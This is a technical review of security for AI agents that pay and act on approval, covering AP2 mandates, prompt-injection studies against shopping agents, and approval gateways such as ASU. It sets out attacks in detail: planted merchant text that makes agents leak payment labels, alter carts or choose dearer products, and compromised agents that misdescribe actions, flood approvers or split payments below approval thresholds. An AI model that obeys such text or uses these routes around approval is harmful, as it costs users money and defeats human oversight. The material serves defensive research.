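The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies many of these ideas to shopping. A user signs limits on what an agent may buy, the agent signs each purchase, and shops and payment companies check both signatures before any money moves. Google launched AP2 in September 2025 with support from more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

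In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). Google also released the current version, v0.2, which added support for purchases that an agent makes while the user is away. A FIDO working group chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as a starting point for a standard. That standard is not finished. In September 2026, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, described the work ahead in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

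AP2 launched with three types of signed record, called mandates. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) explains who signs each one. The user signs an intent mandate, which records what they asked for. The merchant signs a cart mandate, which lists the goods and prices. The user's wallet signs a payment mandate, which authorises payment for that cart with a particular card.

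### Buying a pair of shoes

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* rearranges these records into two types of mandate, one for the checkout and one for the payment, and either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent has not yet arranged, while a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent buys a $199 pair of shoes while the user is away. The agent first drafts two open mandates. Together they contain roughly this:

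```text
item:       SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold, women's size 9
quantity:   1
merchant:   Demo Merchant
payee:      Demo Merchant
amount:     at most $200.00
agent key:  (the agent's public key)
expires:    one hour after signing
```

A screen run by ordinary code, which AP2 calls a trusted surface, shows these limits to the user. If the user approves, for example with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs the mandates with either the user's key or a key belonging to the company that provides the agent. If it uses the company's key, the shop has to trust that the company really asked the user.

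The agent then fills a cart, and the merchant signs it: one pair of shoes for $199. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. Both include a digest of the merchant's cart, so nobody can use them for a different one. The wallet checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks that the token is for this cart. All of these checks must run in ordinary code. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

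purchase goes ahead ⇒ every signature is valid, both mandates contain H(cart), item ∈ allowed items, payee ∈ allowed payees, and amount ≤ $200

If the user is present, the trusted surface shows them the final cart, and their approval produces the closed mandates directly.

AP2's designers assume that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible", so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. They accept that planted text may lead an agent to a bad product, and rely on the signed limits to cap the loss. In the shoe example, an agent that obeyed every instruction on a hostile web page could still buy only that shoe, from that shop, for up to $200.

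The agent might still try to buy the shoes twice. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, but this rule relies on the agent to follow it, and AP2 otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker. Wallets and payment networks may refuse a second purchase but don't have to. The documentation suggests a better arrangement, in which ordinary code controls the agent's key and checks each closed mandate before signing it.

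### Three attacks by a merchant

Louck and colleagues tested what a hostile merchant could achieve by changing only the text of its product descriptions. They ran AP2's unmodified v0.2.0 sample software with 51 invented users. The sample agent they attacked handles purchases with the user present, and it leaves the limits in its mandates empty. The planted text had three different effects:

- **Wallet lookup:** the agent asked the wallet for another user's payment methods, and the wallet returned them.
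- **Altered cart:** the signed cart included an item that the listing had not shown, a changed price, or a total that did not match its lines.
- **Dearer product:** a false claim about the products' availability or history led the agent to recommend the more expensive of two suitable products.

The tests used two versions of Gemini Flash-Lite, the small Google model that AP2's sample agents use by default.

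| Effect | Model | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet lookup | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) | 78.6% to 95.7% |
| Altered cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) | 42.3% to 68.8% |
| Dearer product | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) | 63.4% to 81.4% |

The table's rates for the wallet lookup and the altered cart come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the planted text. In the first round, the wallet lookup attack succeeded 32% of the time and the altered cart attack 14%. The table therefore shows what a persistent attacker can achieve. No human users took part, so the study does not measure how many people would have noticed an altered cart before approving it.

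The wallet lookup exposed a label, such as a card's brand and last four digits, but not the full card number. It worked because the sample wallet let the agent choose whose account to look up. A real wallet may well check who is logged in, but AP2's mandates cannot make that check, because the lookup happens before there is a cart to sign. Louck and colleagues reported the problem, and the protocol's vendor accepted it as a moderate-severity bug.

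### Other models and a consumer product

The attack that steers agents to a more expensive product worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. Larger models were not reliably safer. The attack succeeded 61.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model could give complete answers. The model had seemed immune at first because a limit on output length cut off its answers before they named a product. The attack succeeded 41.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 1.2% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to question the claim or suggest checking it.

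The researchers also tried the wallet lookup on eight models from seven organisations, with 20 attempts on each model and a generic shopping prompt. It never worked on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and always worked on Mistral Large 3. For Google's two models, it worked in 5% of attempts on Gemma 4 and 95% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A wallet company that serves many agents therefore cannot tell from a model's maker how well the model will resist the attack.

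Model developers have trained their models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, but a false claim about a product contains no instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed planted instructions to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios and acted on a false claim in 9 of 32. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough. Across 27 models from six organisations, false claims of this kind succeeded 71.8% of the time.

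A filter can also fail because it covers only some of the text. Google's consumer assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when the researchers pasted in a false claim, but the more expensive one in all 12 trials when it fetched the same claim from a web page. It never recommended the more expensive product when the page lacked the claim. The samples are small, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

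### Binding the lookup and the cart

The researchers' defence, A-VIP, adds a separate check for each effect. To stop the wallet lookup, it prevents the agent from naming an account. The agent sends only its session number, and the wallet identifies the user from the login. The wallet then returns a single-use token that is valid only for a short time and only for that session, cart and merchant. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary access check in the wallet would also stop the leak. Their token also prevents reuse by another merchant.

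To stop the altered cart, A-VIP records each product's identifier, price and currency when the agent sees the listing. It later compares the signed cart with this record:

cart accepted ⇒ every line matches a displayed product and price, no quantity exceeds the request, total = sum of the lines, and the payee is the merchant that displayed the product

This check caught all seven kinds of altered cart in the tests and takes about 0.04 milliseconds. It involves no language model, so rewording the planted text does not help an attacker. But ordinary code has to write the record, because a model that had read the planted text might write down the wrong price.

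Louck and colleagues report no false positives for either check. This follows mostly from the design, since the agent cannot name an account and so cannot name a wrong one, and an honest cart should match its listing. The supporting measurement covers only 68 carts that matched their listings. Real shops could cause some false alarms, because the cart check would reject an honest cart if the shop raised a price after the agent read the listing, or added a delivery charge that neither the listing nor the user's request mentioned.

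A-VIP also includes a scanner for the merchant's text, but its errors show why the researchers did not rely on it. When two models rewrote the planted instructions to evade the scanner, 79% of those meant to alter the cart got past it. The scanner also blocked 12% of harmless texts in a deliberately difficult set of 50.

### Why a false claim passes

Those 68 carts came from attacks that succeeded in putting a more expensive product in the cart. The cart check accepted all of them, as designed, because each cart contained a displayed product at its displayed price.

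Suppose two shops each tell an agent that the cheaper shoe is no longer made, and only one shop is telling the truth. Both agents buy the more expensive shoe, and their carts are identical. Any rule that compares only the cart with the listing must accept both or reject both, and the protocol has no record of whether a shoe is still made. In the other two attacks, code can detect a difference because the login identifies the user and the listing contains the price.

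A signature on the product description would prove only that the merchant wrote it, not that the claim in it is true. A provenance label could mark the agent's choice as influenced by untrusted text, but most of what a shopping agent knows about products comes from merchants, so a rule that blocked every such choice would block most shopping. Checking the claim would require stock records from a source that the merchant does not control.

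If the user set no budget and the cart contains a product more expensive than the cheapest one that fits the request, A-VIP requires the user to confirm the purchase instead of blocking it. This rule flagged all 68 attacked carts. It also required confirmation for all 16 harmless requests where the more expensive product was the right choice and the user had stated no budget. The protection depends on the user reading the confirmation question, and it doesn't stop false claims that promote the cheapest product.

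The rule triggered no questions on eight similar requests that did state a budget. Louck and colleagues count this as an advantage and write that a budget leaves the protection intact. That seems true only if the budget is tight. Someone who allows $200 for shoes that cost $120 would apparently not be asked about a $190 pair.

### Spending caps and payee lists

Users can get much of this protection from limits that AP2 already has, if the software fills them in. AP2's sample agent for purchases made while the user is absent sets a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount. Louck and colleagues applied these two limits to harmful results they had collected from 27 models. The payee list rejected all 634 payments to the wrong recipient. A cap at the expected price rejected all 534 inflated prices and all 567 more expensive products, but the cap accepted all 597 carts with an extra item because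 the total had not changed.

AP2's limit on items should catch those extra items too, because it requires the cart to contain exactly the listed quantities of acceptable products. The researchers did not test this limit. In the shoe example, it would also stop the agent from buying a more expensive shoe, because the list contains only one shoe.

But the agent drafts the list, and if it reads merchants' pages first, a false claim may lead it to list the more expensive shoe. The user may then approve the list without knowing about the cheaper one. Exact limits work well when users know which shoe they want, but a user who asks for "good running shoes under $200" has left the choice to the agent, and the cap only limits how much a bad choice can cost.

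### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard developed a related specification, *Verifiable Intent*, with Google and released it as open source in March 2026. It creates signed evidence of what a user authorised, which a shop, a payment network or the bank that issued the card can check without relying on the agent's logs. Each of them can be given only the part of the evidence they need. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's technology chief, considers the two specifications complementary because AP2 sets out how a user's consent is defined and passed along, and Verifiable Intent is a way to prove it. The FIDO working group is drawing on both.

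Verifiable Intent could probably help prevent bad purchases, although Louck and colleagues class it as a record for settling disputes that cannot prevent them. An IETF draft that builds on Verifiable Intent describes the specification's limits on merchants, items, payees and amounts, which are much like AP2's. A bank that checked these limits before approving a payment could stop a purchase that broke them.

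Neither specification can establish that a merchant's claim was true. The evidence may even count against a misled user, because it would show a valid approval and a cart within the agreed limits. The record would not include the product description that led the agent to the more expensive shoe unless the merchant's signed cart happened to contain it.

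## What makes an approval independent of the agent that asks for it?

AP2 has the user approve a purchase on a screen run by ordinary code. Many agents instead use their own chat to ask for approval before they delete files or email outsiders. Shapira and colleagues recorded a case in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. The approval step gave no protection, because whoever could make the request could also approve it.

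### A two-part test

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

The first condition is that an approval must depend on something the agent cannot read or control. This condition comes from two-factor login, where a password and a one-time code protect an account because an attacker who steals one still lacks the other. If the user types both into the same fake login page, the attacker gets both. An agent can read and write its own chat, so a "yes" there is not an independent approval. A secret stored on the agent's computer also fails the condition, even if the same secret on the user's phone would count as a second factor.

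The second condition rules out approvals that name only a session or a tool. If a user gives the agent a one-time code from their phone, the agent can use it for a different call. A bound approval is valid only for the exact action that the user approved. Jing's system lacked this property when its approvals covered an action's description but not the file that would run.

Kodathala and colleagues add several supporting properties:

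| Property | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Each approval expires and works only once | The agent repeats an approved payment |
| Trusted code writes the approval screen from the call itself | The agent describes one action and requests another |
| An "allow similar" permission keeps the limits the user agreed to | The agent uses it for a new recipient or a larger amount |
| The system limits the number of requests | The agent keeps asking until the user gives in |
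| Each approval leaves a record that others can verify | Nobody can prove later what the user approved |

### The European payment rule

European law already requires much of this for online payments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for how banks and other payment providers check that a payment comes from the payer. The check must use at least two elements, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint, and a breach of one must not make the others unreliable. Together, the elements produce an authentication code, which the provider may accept only once.

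For remote payments, the regulation adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either invalidates the code. The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from alteration.

The rule is narrower in some ways than the test for agents. It covers only the amount and the payee. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the listed payees, so on a literal reading, part of one payee's share could be shifted to another without invalidating the code. The regulation also allows at most five failed attempts in a row before a block, which makes a code harder to guess but doesn't limit how often someone can send the payer a genuine request.

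The rule is hard to apply to agents that pay while the user is away. Tilbury told Out-Law, a legal news service, that a person often has to be present to be shown the amount and payee and to pass checks such as a fingerprint scan. Under AP2's open mandates, for example, a user who approves "at most $200" hasn't yet seen the final price. Tilbury does see ways for agent payments to comply.

On 29 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its position on a successor law, but Parliament still has to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). A compromise text keeps the requirement for strong customer authentication, the legal name for the two-element check (Council of the EU, 2026). Radiocor's *Ue*, an Italian news report, says the new regulation would take effect in stages 18 to 21 months after publication, so the current rule will probably apply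 into 2028.

### From tool call to signed approval

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up (ASU), which extends dynamic linking from the amount and payee to every argument of a tool call. They don't present the idea as new, and Microsoft, among others, had already published a design that ties each approval to a digest of the action. Their contribution is mainly a set of attacks and measurements.

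ASU is a policy gate that runs on a separate machine, which the researchers call a gateway. Suppose the invoice agent wants to pay a supplier. It sends the call to the gateway, which puts the arguments into a standard form and rejects any argument that the tool has not declared. The result is a complete record of the action, roughly like this:

```text
tool:      pay_supplier
account:   41-7730
amount:    4800.00 USD
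memo:      "Invoice 2217"
agent:     invoice-agent
session:   0093
expires:   2026-12-04 09:10
```

The gateway computes a digest of this record, which the researchers write as Δ:

h = H(Δ)

If the gateway's policy requires approval for the payment, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only a reference number. The agent does not receive the text of the approval screen or anything it could use to answer the approval request.

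The user opens the approval page on their own phone. The gateway writes the page from Δ and sends it directly to the phone. If the user agrees, they unlock a passkey, a private key that the phone keeps for one particular service, usually with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The phone then signs a value that combines the digest with the details of this one request:

c = H(h, reference number, nonce, g)

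Here g is the digest of an "allow similar" permission if the user ticked that box, and is empty otherwise. The signature records the user's approval without relying on the gateway's report of it. If a rule required two approvers, each could sign the same digest.

When the agent comes back with the reference number, the gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored Δ. It does not run whatever the agent sends the second time. If the agent sends a different account number, the digests do not match and the gateway refuses the call. In short:

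Δ runs under an approval ⇒ the user's phone signed H(Δ) for that request, and the approval was unexpired and unused

On a laptop, the gateway took about 3.5 milliseconds to handle a call that needed approval and 3.4 to verify the passkey's signature. Nearly all of the delay would therefore come from waiting for the user.

An "allow similar" permission follows the same principle. The gateway writes it from the approved call and fixes every argument except an amount, which has a cap, and some free text, which has a length limit. The agent can never use the permission for a new recipient, account, file or web address. The permission also has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

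### Three assumptions behind the proof

The researchers checked ASU's design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a security protocol over any number of sessions. Tamarin proved that an action can run only if the user approved it, and that each approval works only once. The first result depends on three assumptions:

- The user decides from the trusted part of the screen, ignoring the agent's explanation.
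- Only the phone's owner can register the user's first passkey.
- The approval page shows the same action that it asks the phone to sign.

When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The second assumption matters because an agent that registered a passkey in the user's name could approve its own calls. ASU therefore requires a one-time token, delivered outside the agent's channels, to register a first passkey.

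The third is necessary because a phone doesn't display the value it signs with a passkey, so the user sees only what the page shows. A dishonest gateway could show one payment and get a valid signature for another. The agent can't do this because it has no access to the page, but the user is trusting the gateway's operator, much as a shop trusts the company behind AP2's trusted surface.

### Who writes the approval screen

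A signature identifies the action that the phone approved, but the user may have approved it because of a false description. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design for agents that operate a web browser, compares two ways of producing the text that the user reads. Most current systems use the first:

text = f(label on the web page, words from the model)

text = g(actual details of the action, user's own instruction)

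An attacker can influence both inputs of f. With g, ordinary code takes the recipient and amount from the action itself, and the browser shows them in its own frame, which the web page cannot alter.

ASU also generates its screen from the action. The screen's title lists every recipient, account, web address and file that the call would affect. ASU makes invisible characters visible and warns when it has shortened a long value. Argument names that the agent chose appear in a separate section so that they can't be mistaken for the gateway's labels. The agent can add an explanation, but it appears in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.

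In one test, a user asked an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent added a hidden copy to a stranger but mentioned only the boss in its description of the request. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All of them approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw ASU's screen, which named both recipients.

### Tests with simulated approvers

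Every approver in the study was either a language model or a short program that imitated a person, and the programs' error rates were assumptions. The results can therefore show which designs allow which attacks, but they don't measure how often people notice the attacks.

Binding gave the clearest result. The researchers tried four attacks that happen after approval: changing the arguments, reusing an old approval, applying a standing permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session, and none succeeded against ASU. This is expected from the design, since the gateway cannot run a call that differs from the one the user signed.

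The effect of the screen depended much more on the approver. The researchers replayed 609 AgentDojo attacks in which the agent requested the attacker's action but described the user's task. They compared an approver that checks everything on the screen against the task with one that believes the agent's words whenever it sees any. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| What the approver sees | Approver checks everything shown | Approver trusts the agent's words |
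|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| Only the payee and amount | 5% | 18% |
| ASU's screen with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| ASU's screen without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The first approver is more careful than any real person, so 3% is a best case. The attacks that still succeeded used only actions that the policy allowed without asking, such as fetching a web page. ASU's screen did not help the second approver while it showed the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation cut successful attacks to 5%, which suggests leaving it out, at least when the approver is a person. People may sometimes need to know why an agent is asking to do something, but they could often learn that from the user's original request.

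The row for payee and amount shows that more attacks succeed when the screen shows only the two facts the European rule requires. With a third simulated approver, which sometimes overlooks details, and an agent that described its actions honestly, 20% of attacks succeeded with that screen and 6% with the full screen. An email can be harmful because of its text or an extra recipient, and neither would appear on a screen designed for payments.

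### Language models as approvers

Some agents already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 recent models from nine companies on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests, and told each model what the user had asked for. The models refused 30% of the attacks when given only the agent's description and 98% when given ASU's screen. Refusal rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 52% with only the description and from 90% to 100% with the screen.

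For several kinds of attack, the description contained nothing suspicious. One attack had the same description as a harmless request, so no approver could have told them apart by reading it. When the models saw the full screen, they did worst on attacks where the agent had replaced a detail with a plausible alternative, such as a similar email domain, but they still refused 88% of those.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when given the full screen, and none when given only the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test material. The screen showed placeholder text where the body of an email or report should have been. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the model's stated objection was that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the real report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The flaw explains little of the improvement on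 attacks, because the models would still have refused 92% of them if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder had counted as a miss.

The explanation hardly affected these models, unlike the simulated approver that trusted the agent's words. Removing the explanation changed at most two of any model's 34 decisions. However, the researchers wrote a small, fixed set of attacks. A model approver also reads untrusted input, so an attacker who could keep rewriting the text on the screen might find wording that misleads a particular model. Microsoft's design does not count a model's answer as a person's approval, however good the model is.

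### What the second device adds

ASU sends the approval to a phone, but the phone made no measurable difference. The researchers tested a version that showed the same trusted screen on the agent's own computer and required no signature. This version gave the same result as ASU in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 combinations of an attack and an approver.

The other three results differed because only ASU offered the "allow similar" box. For the simulated approver that sometimes overlooks details, the box cut the success of attacks on a new recipient from 20% to 0%. For a careless one, it raised attack success from 30% to 70%, because one approval also covered later uses.

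The tests could hardly have shown a benefit from the phone, because the attacks took over the agent but never the computer's display. An attacker who controls the whole computer may be able to change what it displays or click the button. The European regulation allows both elements on one device, but then requires separate secure environments and checks that nobody has altered the software. The phone's passkey also produces a signature that an outsider can verify, unlike a click on the computer. An operator who needs neither protection could probably use a trusted screen on the same machine. If the agent runs on the user's phone, the approval would have to come from somewhere else.

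*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a newer design for cases where malicious software may be running beside the agent. A separate program holds the agent's keys in secure hardware. The user first signs limits on what the agent may do, and routine actions within those limits need no further approval. For a high-risk action, such as publishing a software package, the program sends a summary to the user's own device, where a passkey signs the digest of that one action. The procedure is the same whether the agent runs on a laptop or in the cloud.

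Ganesan's program also logs each action it signs or refuses, using a chain of digests. Each signed request includes the latest digest, so the services that receive these requests have evidence of what the log contained. Someone with full control of the computer could stop the program, but would leave a gap that others could detect. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, so the design has no test results to compare with ASU's.

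### Approvals in existing software

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent's loop and tools. They tested nine and read the code of the tenth. One had no approval feature and others had more than one, so the counts below are of approval features rather than runtimes.

The researchers could measure binding in eight of these features. In four, someone could change the action after it was approved, for example by altering the saved state of a paused agent. Three prevented this, and one did so unless the attacker could write directly to its database. In five, an approved action could run twice if someone restored an earlier state, because the approval had no nonce or expiry time of its own. One runtime still had a substitution weakness in its latest release, although an earlier report had listed only older versions as affected.

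None of the seven features tested for flooding limited the number of approval requests. In five runtimes, a single model response could create 20 pending approvals. The researchers also concluded from reading the runtimes' interfaces that none produces a signed record an outsider could verify.

These results describe the features as their makers supply them. A developer can fix several of the problems by adding a nonce, restricting who can resume a paused agent and generating the approval screen from the call's arguments. But a developer who only turns on the approval feature may not know that these changes are needed. The audit left out the widely used coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, whose makers do not publish all of their code.

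Payment and governance software did better at binding. AP2 rejected every attempt to change what a user had signed, and so did Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the software built on its approval design. AP2's sample screen was weaker because it showed a name the merchant had chosen, while the signature covered the merchant's identifier, so two different payees could look the same to the user. Microsoft's toolkit relies on the surrounding software to limit the number of requests, and it accepted 50 pending requests in the test.

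The researchers also tested the form that an MCP server can use to ask the user a question. The form displayed the server's text unchanged, and two payments to different accounts, one a thousand times larger than the other, produced identical forms. Under MCP's specification, developers are supposed to handle sensitive requests another way. If a developer uses the form to approve payments anyway, the approval is not tied to a specific payment or given on a trusted screen.

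### Repeated requests

An agent that cannot forge an approval can still ask for one many times. Without limits, flooding the simulated approver that sometimes overlooks details with requests succeeded every time. ASU allows one pending request per session and six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

The agent needs only one mistaken approval. If the approver wrongly approves 20% of requests, one of the error rates the researchers assumed, an agent with three independent chances succeeds 49% of the time, and one with 30 chances succeeds more than 99% of the time. A stricter limit on attempts would help, but an agent with one chance would still succeed 20% of the time, and under such a limit a user who refused a few badly prepared requests would lock out a legitimate agent.

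Approval also cannot stop actions for which the policy does not require it. In one test, the agent split a $500 payment into ten payments of $50, each too small to require approval, and succeeded every time. A limit on the total stopped this completely. ASU's default policy requires approval again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes. Similarly, the European regulation lets providers skip the two-element check for payments of up to €30, but only while the payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five.

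Asking about every action would close such gaps, but it could tire the approver. The researchers simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each request made the approver more likely to approve the next one. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. They succeeded in 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions the gateway allowed without asking. The ranking of these policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so choosing among them requires evidence from real reviewers.

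## Do reviewers catch harmful requests, and does a second reviewer help?

Much of the evidence about real reviewers comes from developers who use coding agents, because they may answer dozens of approval requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%.

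A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of them. A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see which reviewers notice it.

Anthropic tested whether reviewers catch harmful requests by having a research vendor run sessions with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

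Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no files of their own at risk and may have taken less care than they would at work. But even if developers at work caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half.

### Approving from habit

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully. One interviewee felt that stopping to approve requests defeated the point of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, 76.6% of respondents said they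 look harder at requests that would write or delete data or raise the agent's privileges.

Developers who review their agents' code carefully are not much more careful when approving the agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven kinds of action, such as reading secrets or running destructive commands. Overall, 64% often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Code review can't make up for careless approvals, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

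In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The survey can't establish the cause, but it gives little reason to expect warnings alone to help much.

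*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public bug reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or being able to. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough to decide (a few reports had both problems). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but shows only the command, not what the script will do.

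The figure of 105 isn't a failure rate, because people rarely report a request they refused. It does suggest two problems, since a clearer prompt would help the users who read it but not those who had switched prompts off. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a filesystem that holds an agent's changes aside and shows the user which files changed before making anything permanent. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. The filesystem can't undo an agent's reading a secret, so it asks before allowing access to sensitive files.

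### Four versions of the approval screen

Better information helps people who are paying attention. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four approval screens with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one of the screens to review 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are acceptable, so the reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the user's restriction with the earlier step, when the agent copied the raw rows.

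| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% (66 of 120) | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and exact arguments | 43.3% (52 of 120) | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% (39 of 120) | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% (29 of 120) | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

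For the auditor's report, the last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether this broke the user's rule.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of the combined statement is less certain. It lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment for differences between reviewers and scenarios, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement.

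These results may overstate how well both the reviewers and the screen would work in practice. Half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one harmful request in a whole session and approved it 86% of the time. The tasks also differed, but people probably look less closely for something they rarely see. The study also showed reviewers only correct statements. When Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would have to produce those statements, it missed 13 of 120 violations, so some reviewers would have seen no sign of a problem.

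The same software could also block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, automatic blocking cut the harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell only from 104 to 100 of 120. Checking a rule that code can apply therefore seems a poor use of a reviewer's attention.

### Two people instead of one

Separation of duties is the rule that whoever proposes a sensitive action may not also approve it. Organisations that handle money have long followed it because any one person may make a mistake or steal. For example, the clerk who enters a supplier's invoice may not also release the payment, so a false invoice is paid only if a second person is deceived or joins the fraud. Clark and Wilson brought the rule into computer security theory in 1987. They argued that businesses worried more about fraud and error than about the secrecy that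 military systems protected.

The armed forces use a stricter version, the two-person rule, for nuclear weapons. Two authorised people must be present throughout a task, and each must know enough to recognise a wrong step by the other, so just watching is not enough.

With k-of-n approval, at least k members of a group of n must agree. A firm might require two of its three directors to approve a large payment, so that it can still pay its bills when one is away. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret key into n pieces so that any k pieces recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it. His example was a company whose cheques need three executives' signatures.

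Separation of duties means at least that an agent cannot approve its own tool calls. The user's approval provides one check, but the user wants the task finished and may have passed on the false information that misled the agent. A company might therefore require a colleague's approval as well.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose a reviewer misses one harmful request in ten. If an attacker gets ten harmful requests in front of that reviewer, and each decision is independent, then

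P(at least one gets through) = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Now suppose two reviewers must both approve, and their mistakes are independent. Both miss a given request with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so

P(at least one gets through) = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

If the second reviewer always copies the first, the chance that at least one of ten harmful requests gets through goes back to 65%. If the second reviewer copies half the time and checks properly the other half, the pair misses 5.5% of harmful requests, and that chance is 43%.

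Requiring more approvals also blocks more legitimate work. The table assumes that each reviewer independently approves 10% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of legitimate ones.

| Rule | A harmful request gets through | At least one of ten gets through | A legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| Both of two reviewers | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| Any two of three reviewers | 2.8% | 25% | 2.8% |
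| Two reviewers, one copying the other | 10% | 65% | 10% |

The two-of-three rule works well here because one reviewer's mistake is not enough to approve a harmful request or reject a legitimate one. It takes a third reviewer's time, and it depends on the reviewers being independent as much as the other rules do.

Real people have higher error rates. With the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers approved 24.2% of harmful requests. At that rate, at least one of ten harmful requests would get past a single reviewer 94% of the time and past two independent reviewers 45% of the time. The pair would also approve only 74% of legitimate requests, down from 86% with one reviewer.

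Even that estimate is probably too hopeful, because reviewers can make the same mistakes without copying each other. Some requests are harder to judge than others. If q is the chance that a particular request fools a reviewer, and p is the average of q over all harmful requests, then

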